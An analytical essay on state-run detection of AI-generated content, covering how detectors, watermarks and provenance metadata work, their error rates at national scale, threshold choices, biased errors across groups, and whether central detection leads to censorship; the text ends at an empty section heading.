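# State-run detection of AI-generated content and the control of information

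## What a state detection system does and what it decides

A state detection system is the software, staff and legal powers that a government uses to find synthetic or false material online and act on it. Synthetic content means text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered, which is close to the definition in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Some systems only scan content and report to a ministry, while others can lead to deleted posts or fines.

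Governments have clear reasons to want systems that detect AI-generated content. In 2024 fraudsters on a deepfaked video call tricked an employee at a multinational's Hong Kong branch, and the company lost $25.6 million. In 2025 thieves used a deepfake of Moscow's mayor to rob three residents of the city. *Маркировка данных. Борьба с дипфейками* (Markin, 2025), a lecture from a Russian Academy of Sciences institute on labelling data and countering deepfakes, lists both cases. NIST also cites sexual images of real people made without their consent. Few people object when a state pursues this kind of fraud. The dispute is over political speech, where it matters a great deal which part of the system makes each decision.

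### One video, from collection to sanction

In a hypothetical case, a thirty-second clip on a messaging channel appears to show a regional governor telling aides that floodwater has contaminated the town reservoir and that the public must not find out.

The system first collects posts. Software copies public posts that match a list of words, faces or accounts, and citizens and platforms send in others. The governor's face is on the list, so the system picks up the clip within minutes. Because whoever wrote the list chose what to look for, a fake that flatters the governor may never enter the system, and no later step can correct that omission.

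Next, the software checks the file for a record of its origin and for hidden marks. It also runs a detector, a program that estimates from the file alone whether AI made it and returns a score. An official or an engineer at the contractor has already chosen the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. A clip that scores 0.87 goes forward if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9.

A human reviewer now opens the flagged clip and looks for other evidence, such as where the governor was that day, who posted the clip first, and whether a longer recording exists. The reviewer probably also phones the governor's office, which denies everything. The software estimated whether AI produced the file, but the reviewer wants to know whether the governor said these words, and perhaps whether the reservoir is contaminated. The easiest witness to reach on both points is the governor, whom the clip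 embarrasses.

The agency might then label the post "AI-generated", announce that the clip is a deepfake of the governor, or announce that reports of a contaminated reservoir are false. These are different claims, though they can look like stronger and weaker versions of the same one, and only the label rests on the detector alone. Suppose a water-company employee saw real test results showing contamination, was afraid to speak openly, and made the clip to get the news out. The label and the deepfake announcement would then be accurate, but the announcement about the reservoir would be wrong.

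The last step is the sanction. The authority orders the platform to delete the clip or block the channel, and a court may fine whoever posted it. Some countries have false-news laws, which penalise spreading information that the authorities deem untrue. These laws can also apply to people who believed the clip when they forwarded it. Anyone who wants to contest the fine has to challenge the verdict, which is based on a score from software that outsiders may be unable to inspect.

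A detection system can check whether content is AI-generated separately from whether it is true, as one non-state service does. TrueMedia's *Tools*, a page from a Georgetown University project, lists one check for whether AI generated an image or sound file and another for whether a text is true. A human reviews every decision a model makes. Users submit their own files, and the service cannot fine anyone.

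### Detectors, watermarks and provenance metadata

Detection relies on several kinds of evidence, which lawmakers often fail to distinguish. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 policy documents from the United States and the European Union, 43 of them bills or laws, and found inconsistent terminology throughout. The documents sometimes use "AI watermarking" loosely to mean every technique.

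A detector looks for traces that AI generation tends to leave in a file, so it can in principle examine any file, even if the person who made it and the maker of the model refuse to cooperate. But its result is always an estimate, and even a good detector misclassifies some files.

A watermark is a signal that the generating tool hides in the content and that a matching detector can find. It may be in the pixels of an image, the frequencies of a sound file or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, slight biases in a text's choice of words. The detector runs a statistical test. For example, a text generator might favour words from a secret half of the vocabulary. An ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 words from that half. If a passage contains 140, the detector reports a watermark, because fewer than one in ten million ordinary passages would contain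 that many by chance. The test's result is a p-value, which *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) defines as the probability of seeing such content if nobody had watermarked it.

A positive reading is therefore strong evidence that a particular family of tools produced or edited the file, but a negative reading shows much less. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID watermark detector to the public. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. The portal carries the notice "This is not a general AI detector". A clean result may mean that a person made the file, that another company's model made it, that the file predates the watermark, or that heavy editing removed it. Positive readings can also be wrong, because attackers can forge some watermarks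 and so mark human work as synthetic.

Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that states who or what made the file and how it changed afterwards. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped found. A signer, such as a camera or an image generator, signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and any tampering with the record invalidates the signature. According to *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), signed metadata is the only current approach that a forger without the secret key cannot imitate. It is also the easiest to lose. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, stripped the metadata on which many services rely just by saving an AI-generated video to a laptop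 and uploading it to another platform.

So a missing provenance record proves nothing, and an intact one proves who signed and what the signer asserted. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, because trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A government press office can sign a staged video, and the signature will verify. Who gets onto the list of trusted signers is a governance question that becomes more pressing as synthetic media spreads.

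Companies increasingly combine these methods. OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark on its images, since the metadata carries more detail and the watermark better survives a screenshot. The governor's clip would probably have neither, because someone who wants to deceive can use an open-source model that adds no marks, and the messaging channel may strip any metadata. Young and colleagues therefore treat detectors as the main line of defence against hostile use of such models. A government that hopes to act on the results will often have only the detector's estimate as evidence in the cases it most wants to catch.

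### Synthetic, false and unlawful

Even if the estimate were always right, it would only establish whether AI made a file. Whether a claim is false depends on the facts, and whether a post is unlawful depends on a particular country's rules. The four posts below illustrate the difference.

| Post | Made by AI? | False? | Unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made satire of a minister | Yes | It shows events that never happened, but asks nobody to believe them | Not where the law protects parody |
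| Genuine video of a protest | No | No, unless the caption gives the wrong place or date | Only where the law restricts the protest or its coverage |
| True leaked document, read aloud by a synthetic voice | Yes | No | Perhaps, under a secrecy law that would apply to any voice |
| False claim typed by a person | No | Yes | Only if it amounts to something like fraud or defamation, or a false-news law covers it |

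A perfect detector flags the satire and the leak and clears the protest video and the lie. The lie is the only one of the four posts meant to deceive people.

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that the intention to deceive defines disinformation, whatever tool the deceiver uses. People can fabricate harmful lies without AI, and a language model can write accurate health advice. Even perfect detection would not show whether a message is accurate or manipulative, or what its author intended. Germani and Spitale also worry that an audience that learns to distrust content labeled "AI-generated" may come to trust whatever lacks the label.

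Their argument holds for text, but it needs a limit for recordings, because a recording is itself a kind of testimony. If AI generated the governor's clip, the clip does not record the governor speaking, and viewers who thought it did were wrong about a fact. Detection settles that question, which is why deepfakes are the strongest case for it. It still does not show what state the reservoir is in. Nor does it help when someone presents a genuine recording as footage of another event, which NIST uses as an example of content that can pass every technical check and still mislead.

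An accurate flag can also do damage. An "AI-generated" label on the leaked document is correct, since the voice is synthetic, but listeners may well think it applies to the document itself, and a ministry with something to hide has little reason to correct them. The protest video is vulnerable in a less obvious way. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which somebody uses a generator to make a close synthetic copy of a real image, has a detector correctly identify the copy as synthetic, and then uses that result to dispute the original.

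Even whether something was "made by AI" is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A newsroom may use AI to transcribe an interview and suggest a headline, and an artist may paint over a generated sketch. Germani and Spitale point out that a watermark cannot show how much of such work is human. Phone cameras already apply AI corrections to ordinary photographs. Somebody has to decide which alterations count, and that decision can easily involve a judgement about meaning. Markin's lecture defines a deepfake as fake media produced by deep learning in order to falsify content, so the definition includes an intention to falsify. The lecture treats edits such as compression or a changed frame rate as permissible. It classes face swaps as deepfakes, along with cutting out a segment or slowing a recording down, which anyone can do with ordinary editing software.

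Legislators face the same choice. Among the American bills that Fábrega and colleagues collected, A 7106 covers any content that includes synthetic media, which includes both the satire and the leak. H 5450 covers only media that a reasonable person would mistake for a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct. That wording would exclude obvious satire, and also the leak if its synthetic voice imitates nobody in particular. But an official or a judge would then have to decide what a reasonable viewer would believe, which no detector measures.

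### The roles a state can take

A government can take part in this chain without controlling all of it. Its lightest role is to set standards without judging individual posts. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers of generative AI to tell users when realistic voices, images or videos come from an AI system. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to give the public a tool that recognises their own systems' output. Such laws may require explicit labels, which users can see or hear, or implicit ones, which only machines can read. Mantzarlis calls this a "grand bargain" in which developers remain more or less free to build general-purpose tools so long as they invest in transparency.

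A government can also buy or fund detection tools. IANS reported in *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (July 2026) that India's government had approved 13 projects for deepfake detection, including a framework called Saakshya from two of the Indian Institutes of Technology. Funding gives a government some say over which fakes the tools are trained to catch, but it does not by itself give officials access to the tools.

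Running the detector is a bigger step, because the operator chooses what to collect and where to set the threshold. The operator is often a private company. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reports that in November 2026 TikTok began to let politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent. TikTok runs the search, so a politician who uses the tool is a complainant rather than the detector's operator.

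Two further roles do not require a detector. A ministry can declare claims false or confirmed. An authority can order platforms to remove posts or block accounts, or refer the case to prosecutors.

In state-run detection infrastructure, a public authority controls detection, and it or another arm of the same state also issues verdicts on truth or orders removal. The authority can control detection without owning the system, for example when a contractor operates the software or the law obliges platforms to search on the authority's behalf. Setting standards or funding research does not meet the definition, though either can make such a system easier to build. The mildest case is an agency that detects and publishes its findings but has no power to remove posts. A government that fills all five roles controls the whole process. Russia, China and the European Union each combine the roles differently.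 A state that orders posts removed without using detection falls outside the definition, though it may still be practicing a much older form of censorship.

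## How detectors fail, and what their errors mean across a whole country

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy on files similar to its training data. Accuracy often falls steeply on posts that people have edited, compressed and reshared. When a government screens millions of posts a day, even a small error rate produces many wrong flags, and the government acts on those as well as on the correct results.

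### What a detector learns and why it weakens

To build a detector, developers collect genuine and synthetic files, label each one, and adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. They don't specify what a fake looks like, so the network uses whatever differences help it separate them. For images and video, this is often a faint pattern in the fine detail that generators leave when they enlarge an image and clean up its noise. Other detectors examine how a scene changes from frame to frame, and some newer ones use general-purpose AI models to check whether a picture makes sense.

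A detector may learn to tell human from machine texts by a difference that has nothing to do with AI, such as length. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) trained detectors on Kazakh texts. One of them wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length, but 24.4% when the passages were cut to their first 50 words. The machine-written texts in the training data were shorter than the human ones, so the detector had probably learned, in part, to treat short texts as machine-written.

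New generators leave different traces from old ones. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. One of them, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025. The other five declined too. Their false-positive rates (the share of genuine images they wrongly flagged) hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is that newer fakes resemble genuine images more closely.

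Compression does similar damage within hours. Platforms usually compress a file each time somebody reposts it, which discards fine detail. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, repeatedly re-encoded one set of videos, imitating the settings of X, TikTok, WhatsApp and other services. They measured the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random synthetic file a higher score than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC of WaveRep, a detector that uses fine detail, fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 within five rounds. Compression had removed the faint stray edges that generated frames showed across smooth areas such as sky and smoke, and had left the same compression marks on real and generated frames.

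Some detectors make the opposite error with phone footage, because hunting autofocus and low-light grain create irregularities that they mistake for signs of generation. For D3, the detector with the best AUC in the same test, the false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine videos with such effects than on ordinary genuine videos. Witnesses to a riot or an arrest are likely to have shaky, grainy phone footage of this kind.

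Partial edits are harder still to detect, because most of the file is real. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score for the whole image drifts towards "real" when only a small region is synthetic. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the original photographs behind 20 AI edits and ran 24 detectors on both versions. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors classified both versions as genuine. No detector distinguished the two versions in a pair from a Chinese news report about somebody who had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* lists several image detection services for platforms, and only the "Ultra" version covers partial AI editing.

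### Tests on content that people actually shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia's checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Open-source detectors that had an AUC close to 1 on older academic tests (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) did little better than guessing. Their average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The best commercial products were right on 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The researchers estimated that a trained human analyst would be right at least 90% of the time.

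The test probably overstates how hard ordinary posts are to classify, since people mostly submitted files they could not judge themselves. But the audio figure may be too generous, because when the team could not trace a clip's source, it labelled the clip fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Retraining helps a good deal. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned a simple open-source image detector more carefully and reached 81% on the same benchmark, almost level with the best commercial product. Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fake Speech Wild*, collected 254 hours of speech from four platforms popular with Chinese speakers. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags genuine speech. Their best model's rate was 0.2%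 on the standard benchmark it was trained on and 33% on the social media speech. More varied training data cut the second figure to 17%, and adding some of the social media speech and artificial noise cut it to 12%. A state could keep a detector useful by retraining it constantly, but it would probably still be weakest on the newest generators. Young and colleagues recommend test sets that change over time and include high-stakes uses around the world, so that detectors are not judged by outdated scores.

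The 2026 tests include newer generators, and the results are mostly worse. Chrysidis and colleagues used about 21,700 images that contributors to X's Community Notes, a crowd-sourced fact-checking system, had marked as misleading. Half were AI-generated and half were genuine images with misleading captions. The six detectors caught between 41% and 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the genuine ones. Software assigned most of the labels, and its labels matched a manual check on about nine images in ten, so some of the apparent detector errors are labeling errors. In the larger collection behind this test, 60% of the misleading images and 76% of the misleading videos were genuine media with a false caption, which even a flawless detector would not flag.

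*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the scenes that governments worry about most. The researchers took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to produce 16,056 synthetic continuations from the opening frames. Seven conventional detectors had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57, which is about as good as guessing. AI models fine-tuned to spot generated video caught 46% of the fakes on average, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated what happens to a clip as people share it. The exact figure may not carry over to a real platform, but Liu and colleagues also found that detection got worse after sharing. None of their 18 video detectors caught more than 15% of fakes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos.

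The best result on images came from a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 600 AI images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Gemini caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs, while ten purpose-built image detectors caught 28% on average and wrongly flagged 12%. General-purpose models have an advantage because they can draw on facts about the world. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that fire. When the researchers removed the surrounding post and its caption, the share of fakes that general-purpose models caught fell by 13 percentage points.

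This advantage is a concern for anyone who wants to keep "made by AI" separate from "false". A model that rejects a picture because the event never happened is partly judging whether the claim is true, based on the account of events it learned in training. The model might therefore reject genuine footage of something that officials deny or that nobody has reported yet. The genuine photographs in this test included unusual events, and Gemini rarely flagged them, but they came with photographers' credits or editorial records, so the events were already public knowledge.

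Developers' own figures look very different. *В России разработали детектор, определяющий дипфейки* (Kadukov, 2026) reports that a detector from the Russian company VisionLabs reached 99.3% accuracy in test conditions. *Russia unveils deepfake detection service with up to 98% accuracy* (Kim) gives 98.03% for KodikScan, a Russian service for the general public. Both figures may well be accurate for the files tested, but neither comes with a false-positive rate or a description of those files. VisionLabs itself stresses that its detector needs constant updating, and KodikScan's makers call its result a prompt for further checks, not a final verdict.

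A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake, and noted that a program that always answers "fake" would score 79%. The best detector, Neural Defend, was right on 96% of the images it judged, but it wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 genuine ones. Twenty-one images are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms precisely, but a government that scans mostly genuine posts needs to know that rate.

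### The same detector across 100 million posts

Suppose a country's users publish 100 million posts a day and the base rate, the share of posts that are synthetic, is 1%. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, which is better than any detector did in the field tests above.

If 1 million of 100 million posts are synthetic, a detector that catches 90% of them flags 900,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 99 million genuine posts, that adds 1.98 million false flags. Only 31% of the 2.88 million flagged posts are then synthetic, even though the detector is right about 98% of genuine posts. This happens because genuine posts outnumber synthetic ones by 99 to 1.

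If s is the base rate (the share of posts that are synthetic), c the share of synthetic posts caught and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is sc / (sc + (1 − s)f). Suppose the base rate rises to 60% of 100 million posts, with c at 90% and f at 2%. The detector correctly flags 54 million posts and wrongly flags 800,000, so about 98.5% of its flags are correct. But 6 million of the 45.2 million unflagged posts are also synthetic, so anyone who assumes an unflagged post is authentic will be wrong about 13% of the time.

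The table repeats the sum with error rates from the 2026 tests.

| Detector | Synthetic caught | Genuine wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, 1% synthetic | Flags that are right, 60% synthetic | Synthetic share of unflagged posts, 60% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 2% | 31% | 98.5% | 13% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash on images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 28% | 98% | 38% |
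| GPT-5-mini on images (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 55% | 15% | 4% | 85% | 44% |
| WaveRep on videos (Liu and colleagues) | 14% | 1% | 12% | 95% | 57% |

Detectors probably do better on everyday posts than these rows suggest, because the researchers chose difficult material. The rows are more relevant to disputed political images and videos, which resemble that material.

Many flags would also be wrong at the accuracy developers report. If a detector were right about 99.3% of synthetic posts and 99.3% of genuine ones, 41% of its flags would be wrong at a base rate of 1%. At 98.03%, two thirds would be wrong. In *Практический опыт VisionLabs в области выявления дипфейков*, a presentation to a Russian interdepartmental working group on deepfakes, Deshkina (2026) gave figures between 96% and 99.7% for different uses of the VisionLabs detector. The 96% appears to be its accuracy at recognising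 genuine people. That may be adequate for a bank's video calls, but a detector that wrongly flagged 4% of genuine posts would produce nearly 4 million false flags a day in the example.

A defender of state detection can fairly reply that no sensible agency would scan everything. If officials check only clips that citizens have reported or that show a minister's face, perhaps 30% will be synthetic. In 1,000 such clips, the same detector would correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 14, so 95% of its flags would be right. This is a good argument for narrow searches, and it also applies to a fraud unit that checks suspicious calls. But a narrow search depends more on who chooses the faces and topics to check.

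A second detector could also help. If two detectors with these error rates made independent mistakes, and the system acted only when both flagged a post, 95% of flags would be right even at a base rate of 1%. But detectors tend to fail on the same files. At least three quarters of the 24 detectors that Yu and colleagues tested missed the same 37% of AI images. Liu and colleagues found that camera effects increased false alarms in three video detectors.

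People could check every flag instead. At two minutes each, 2.88 million flags a day would take 96,000 hours of work, or 12,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who only watched or listened would often be wrong. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, viewers were right about 55% of the time and called roughly one genuine clip in three fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), which compares listening tests from 2021 and 2026, shows that people have become no better at spotting fake speech but now accept genuine recordings only 64% of the time, down from 73%. An automated detector was right about 95% of the time on the same task. Reviewers who look for the original source can do much better, but they need more than two minutes. An agency with too few reviewers will be tempted to rely on the detector's score alone.

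### The threshold as a policy choice

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more synthetic posts but also flags more genuine ones. Default settings follow no common standard. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the commercial detectors Hive and TruthScan ranked images well, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, they flagged none of the 21 genuine images but caught only 30% and 35% of the fakes. On the videos that Liu and colleagues used, D3 flagged 44% of genuine clips at its default setting, and FIRE flagged every clip.

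The right threshold for flagging a post depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let F be the harm of wrongly flagging a genuine post, M the harm of missing a synthetic one, and p the probability that a post is synthetic. Flagging does less harm on average than leaving the post alone only if p is greater than F / (F + M). A bank may consider a missed deepfake nine times worse than a delay for an honest customer, and so should flag anything above 10%. Somebody who considers a wrongly deleted political post nine times worse than a surviving fake should flag only posts above 90%. These weights are judgements about fraud and free speech that engineers cannot derive from data. In a state system, an official or a contractor makes them, perhaps without noticing.

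The base rate also affects p, so a detector's score is not p, even when it looks like a percentage. In the worked example, a flagged post has a 31% chance of being synthetic when 1% of all posts are, and a 98.5% chance when 60% are. With the same detector, a rule that deletes every flagged post would fail the 90% test in the first case and pass it in the second. A state can also attach milder consequences to weaker evidence, as China does with labels that distinguish confirmed from suspected synthetic content.

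Thresholds can also differ from one user to another. Deshkina's slides advertise that VisionLabs adjusts the balance between catches and false alarms for each use, which is normal and sensible engineering. But a state could use the same control to treat speakers differently. If an operator set the threshold at 0.6 for independent channels and 0.95 for the state broadcaster, the system would flag the clip of the governor and the reservoir, which scored 0.87, on an independent channel but pass it on state television. The agency could truthfully say that the software had flagged the clip and that it used the same software for everyone. It could also lower the threshold for one topic in the weeks before an election.

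If the threshold were secret, outsiders could not discover this, because they would see which posts were flagged but not the scores of those that passed. A legitimate reason for some secrecy is that a forger who knows the threshold and can query the detector can adjust a file until it passes. That is not a reason to withhold the threshold from an auditor or a court.

A person whose post the system flags may find it hard to contest the result. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts AI text detectors with plagiarism checkers. A plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, so anyone can compare the two texts. A text detector returns a verdict and a score but no evidence that an accused writer could rebut.

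### Unequal error rates

Even if a state honestly applies one threshold to everyone, it will treat groups differently when the detector makes more errors on some groups than on others. *FairReL* (2026) tested a standard face detector on six demographic groups at one shared threshold and found the highest false-positive rate for genuine faces of Black women. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an 8.3% gap in error rates between skin tones for another common detector, although average AUCs above 98% are normal in the field. Training data are a likely cause, since *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the faces in them were overwhelmingly white. However, Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour on their images, though they suspect the detectors performed too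 poorly overall for a difference to show.

Speech detectors have similar gaps. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on about 0.9 million recordings and found that most were biased by gender, age and accent. On average, the six also flagged genuine speech as fake more often when the speaker stuttered. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, retrained audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English. In *SCDF* (2025), detectors were less likely to catch synthetic speech that imitated older speakers, whom telephone fraudsters often target.

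*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes seven text detectors that wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. The flagged essays used more predictable words, which detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays. Ozaman mentions a Czech replication that found no systematic bias against non-native speakers, so the effect may depend on the language or the detector.

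Ozaman's results for Kazakh are the most useful for a state with several languages. It tested five public detectors, all built for English, on 1,530 human-written passages that predate ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of them and another, Fakespot, flagged 25.5%. If 5% of submitted texts were machine-written, 97% of the first detector's flags and 93% of Fakespot's would be on human-written texts. With thresholds raised to a level meant to flag only 1% of human texts, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written ones. A later check of 52 of the human passages found defects in 19, but Fakespot also flagged 9 of the 33 without defects.

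Suppose that 5% of the genuine posts in the 100-million example are in a minority language, and that the detector wrongly flags 25.5% of these and 2% of the rest. The minority's posts would then account for 40% of all false flags. This could happen unintentionally if an agency bought a detector that works well in the capital's language but less well in the minority's. The problem can be at least partly fixed. Ozaman built a Kazakh detector that wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of text from the generators it had trained on, but only 61% of text from two models made in Kazakhstan. Ozaman also chose the final design after seeing test results, so the detector might do worse on a fresh test.

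### Watermarks at national scale

Watermarks avoid most false positives. In the earlier example of a 200-word text, the error rate was below one in ten million. At that rate, a watermark reader that checked 99 million genuine posts a day would wrongly flag fewer than ten. A state that wants few false accusations would do better to act on watermarks than on detector scores.

A detector that relies on marks still misses synthetic posts without a readable one. If half of all synthetic posts carried such a mark, even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the other half, which would probably include most deliberate deception.

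Marks are also less secure against a capable attacker than their error rates suggest, because those rates cover only accidental errors. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites experiments on fingerprints, the traces that identify a particular generator, in which attackers with full access to the system removed or forged them more than 80% of the time. The figure would be lower for attackers without that access, and it does not apply directly to every watermark. In a state system, forgery is a more serious danger than removal. An official may reasonably doubt a detector's score of 0.87, but is unlikely to doubt a result with a one-in-ten-million error rate, even when somebody has planted the mark on genuine footage.

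## The argument that central detection becomes censorship

A ministry could suppress a great deal of true speech by accident. In the example of 100 million posts, one that deleted everything its detector flagged would remove nearly two million genuine posts a day. The argument against central detection goes further. It predicts that officials will use such a system to suppress true speech on purpose, because they will have the means, a motive and nobody to stop them. The argument has five premises:

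1. The authority sees what people publish.
2. The authority defines what counts as fake.
3. Its verdict leads to removal or punishment.
4. The people affected cannot appeal to an independent body.
5. Officials gain from suppressing some true speech.

According to the argument, if all five premises hold, the system will suppress lawful and true speech. "Lawful" here must mean protected by international law on free expression, since a government can make almost any speech illegal at home by passing a statute. The prediction also assumes that officials who can act on their interests unchecked will sometimes do so. Few people would dispute that, so the argument depends on whether the five premises are true.

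### Objections to the premises

A state can use central detection for censorship without seeing everything, because a censor mainly needs to find posts that are spreading, and those are usually public. Many messaging apps encrypt private conversations, but a system that matches public posts against a list of faces and topics will still find many of the spreading posts. The argument fails for some police units, which open only the files that victims send them, because officials there have much less chance to go looking for critics.

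A technical definition could in principle keep politics out of the verdict, since a watermark is either readable or not. Laws often go well beyond technical definitions. In *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (2024), CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, examined 32 pieces of legislation against fake news. It reports that fewer than a quarter define the term and that government-controlled bodies often decide what is false. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws, drafts and policies on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025, and found that 104 (25%) empower some body to rule on truth. Usually a minister or an agency seems to make the first decision, and a court is involved only on appeal.

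Some systems add information without deleting anything. Under Singapore's false-news law, known as POFMA, the authorities usually order a correction notice and leave the original post online. Abbas and colleagues count 146 correction orders in 92 cases by July 2026. Readers see both versions, which is arguably more speech. But whoever wrote the post must carry the government's statement or risk a penalty, even if the post was right. The authorities have also used the law repeatedly against a small group. Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, describe its targets as activists and opposition politicians, while Abbas and colleagues say the evidence does not show whether enforcement is selective or the same people keep breaking the law. Harsher powers are common elsewhere. Of the 409 instruments, 41% allow removal orders and 59% allow prison sentences.

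Appeals are also more common than the argument suggests. Among the instruments that let a body rule on truth, 70% expressly provide for judicial review or appeal, compared with 40% of the other instruments. How much this helps depends on whether the judges are independent and how quickly they act. If the governor's clip about the reservoir had been genuine and a court had taken eight months to restore it, the town would have been drinking the water all that time.

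Officials have reasons to be honest, too. If an agency calls genuine footage fake and somebody exposes the mistake, fewer people will believe the agency about the next real forgery. This deters officials only where newspapers, courts or opposition parties are free to expose them. Dragomir (2025), in *Probing the paradox*, reports that 84% of 601 state and public media companies in 170 countries lack editorial autonomy, which means many governments both spread claims and police them. Dragomir also describes a Romanian documentary about a general's heroism in a 2004 battle in Iraq. By Dragomir's account, the battle took place a year earlier and the general was not there. He later became defence minister and then prime minister, so a fact-checking unit in the defence ministry would have had to rule against its own minister.

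In the interview study *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025), people who have lived under censorship describe a similar pattern. A participant from Venezuela said censorship had allowed the government to spread misinformation. These are personal impressions, but the premise only requires that officials sometimes benefit from silencing a true claim.

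### The same software in two countries

Suppose two imaginary countries, Arden and Brava, use the same detector with the same threshold of 0.8. In both, somebody posts a short, grainy but genuine phone recording of a minister admitting to a bribe. The detector gives it a score of 0.87, so both systems wrongly flag it as AI-generated.

In Arden the agency may only publish its finding and score and ask the platform to attach a label. The person who posted the recording goes to court, and the judge has an independent laboratory examine the original file on the phone. Meanwhile a newspaper interviews another person who was in the room, and the label comes off after three days.

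In Brava the law forbids spreading information that the ministry deems untrue. The platform has an hour to delete the recording, the person who posted it is fined, and the only appeal is to the ministry that issued the verdict. The newspaper does not report the story, because repeating the claim would also be an offence.

The detector made the same mistake in both countries, but only Brava suppressed the recording. The outcomes differed because of what happened after the flag and who could overturn it. Arden's system still did some harm, since three days of doubt could decide a close election. A new government in Arden could also copy Brava's law within weeks, and the scanning system would already be running.

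Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, studied 153 projects, mostly telecommunications and surveillance equipment, that the Chinese company Huawei supplied to 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used data from countries that received no Huawei equipment to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without it. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. In democracies they found no clear or consistent effect, although filtering and monitoring may have increased slightly.

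Strong courts, free media and an active civil society appeared to protect democracies. In 2020 Costa Rican prosecutors raided the president's offices over a unit that had quietly compiled confidential personal data, and the president closed the unit. In Zambia, an elected government's security forces used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' messages. Such protections can weaken. In 2023 Dragomir's project reclassified Costa Rica's public broadcaster from independent to government-controlled.

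The study is the best available evidence that institutions determine what a government does with a tool, but the equipment was largely networks and cameras, not deepfake detectors, and the repression scores come from experts' judgements.

### False-news laws and jailed journalists

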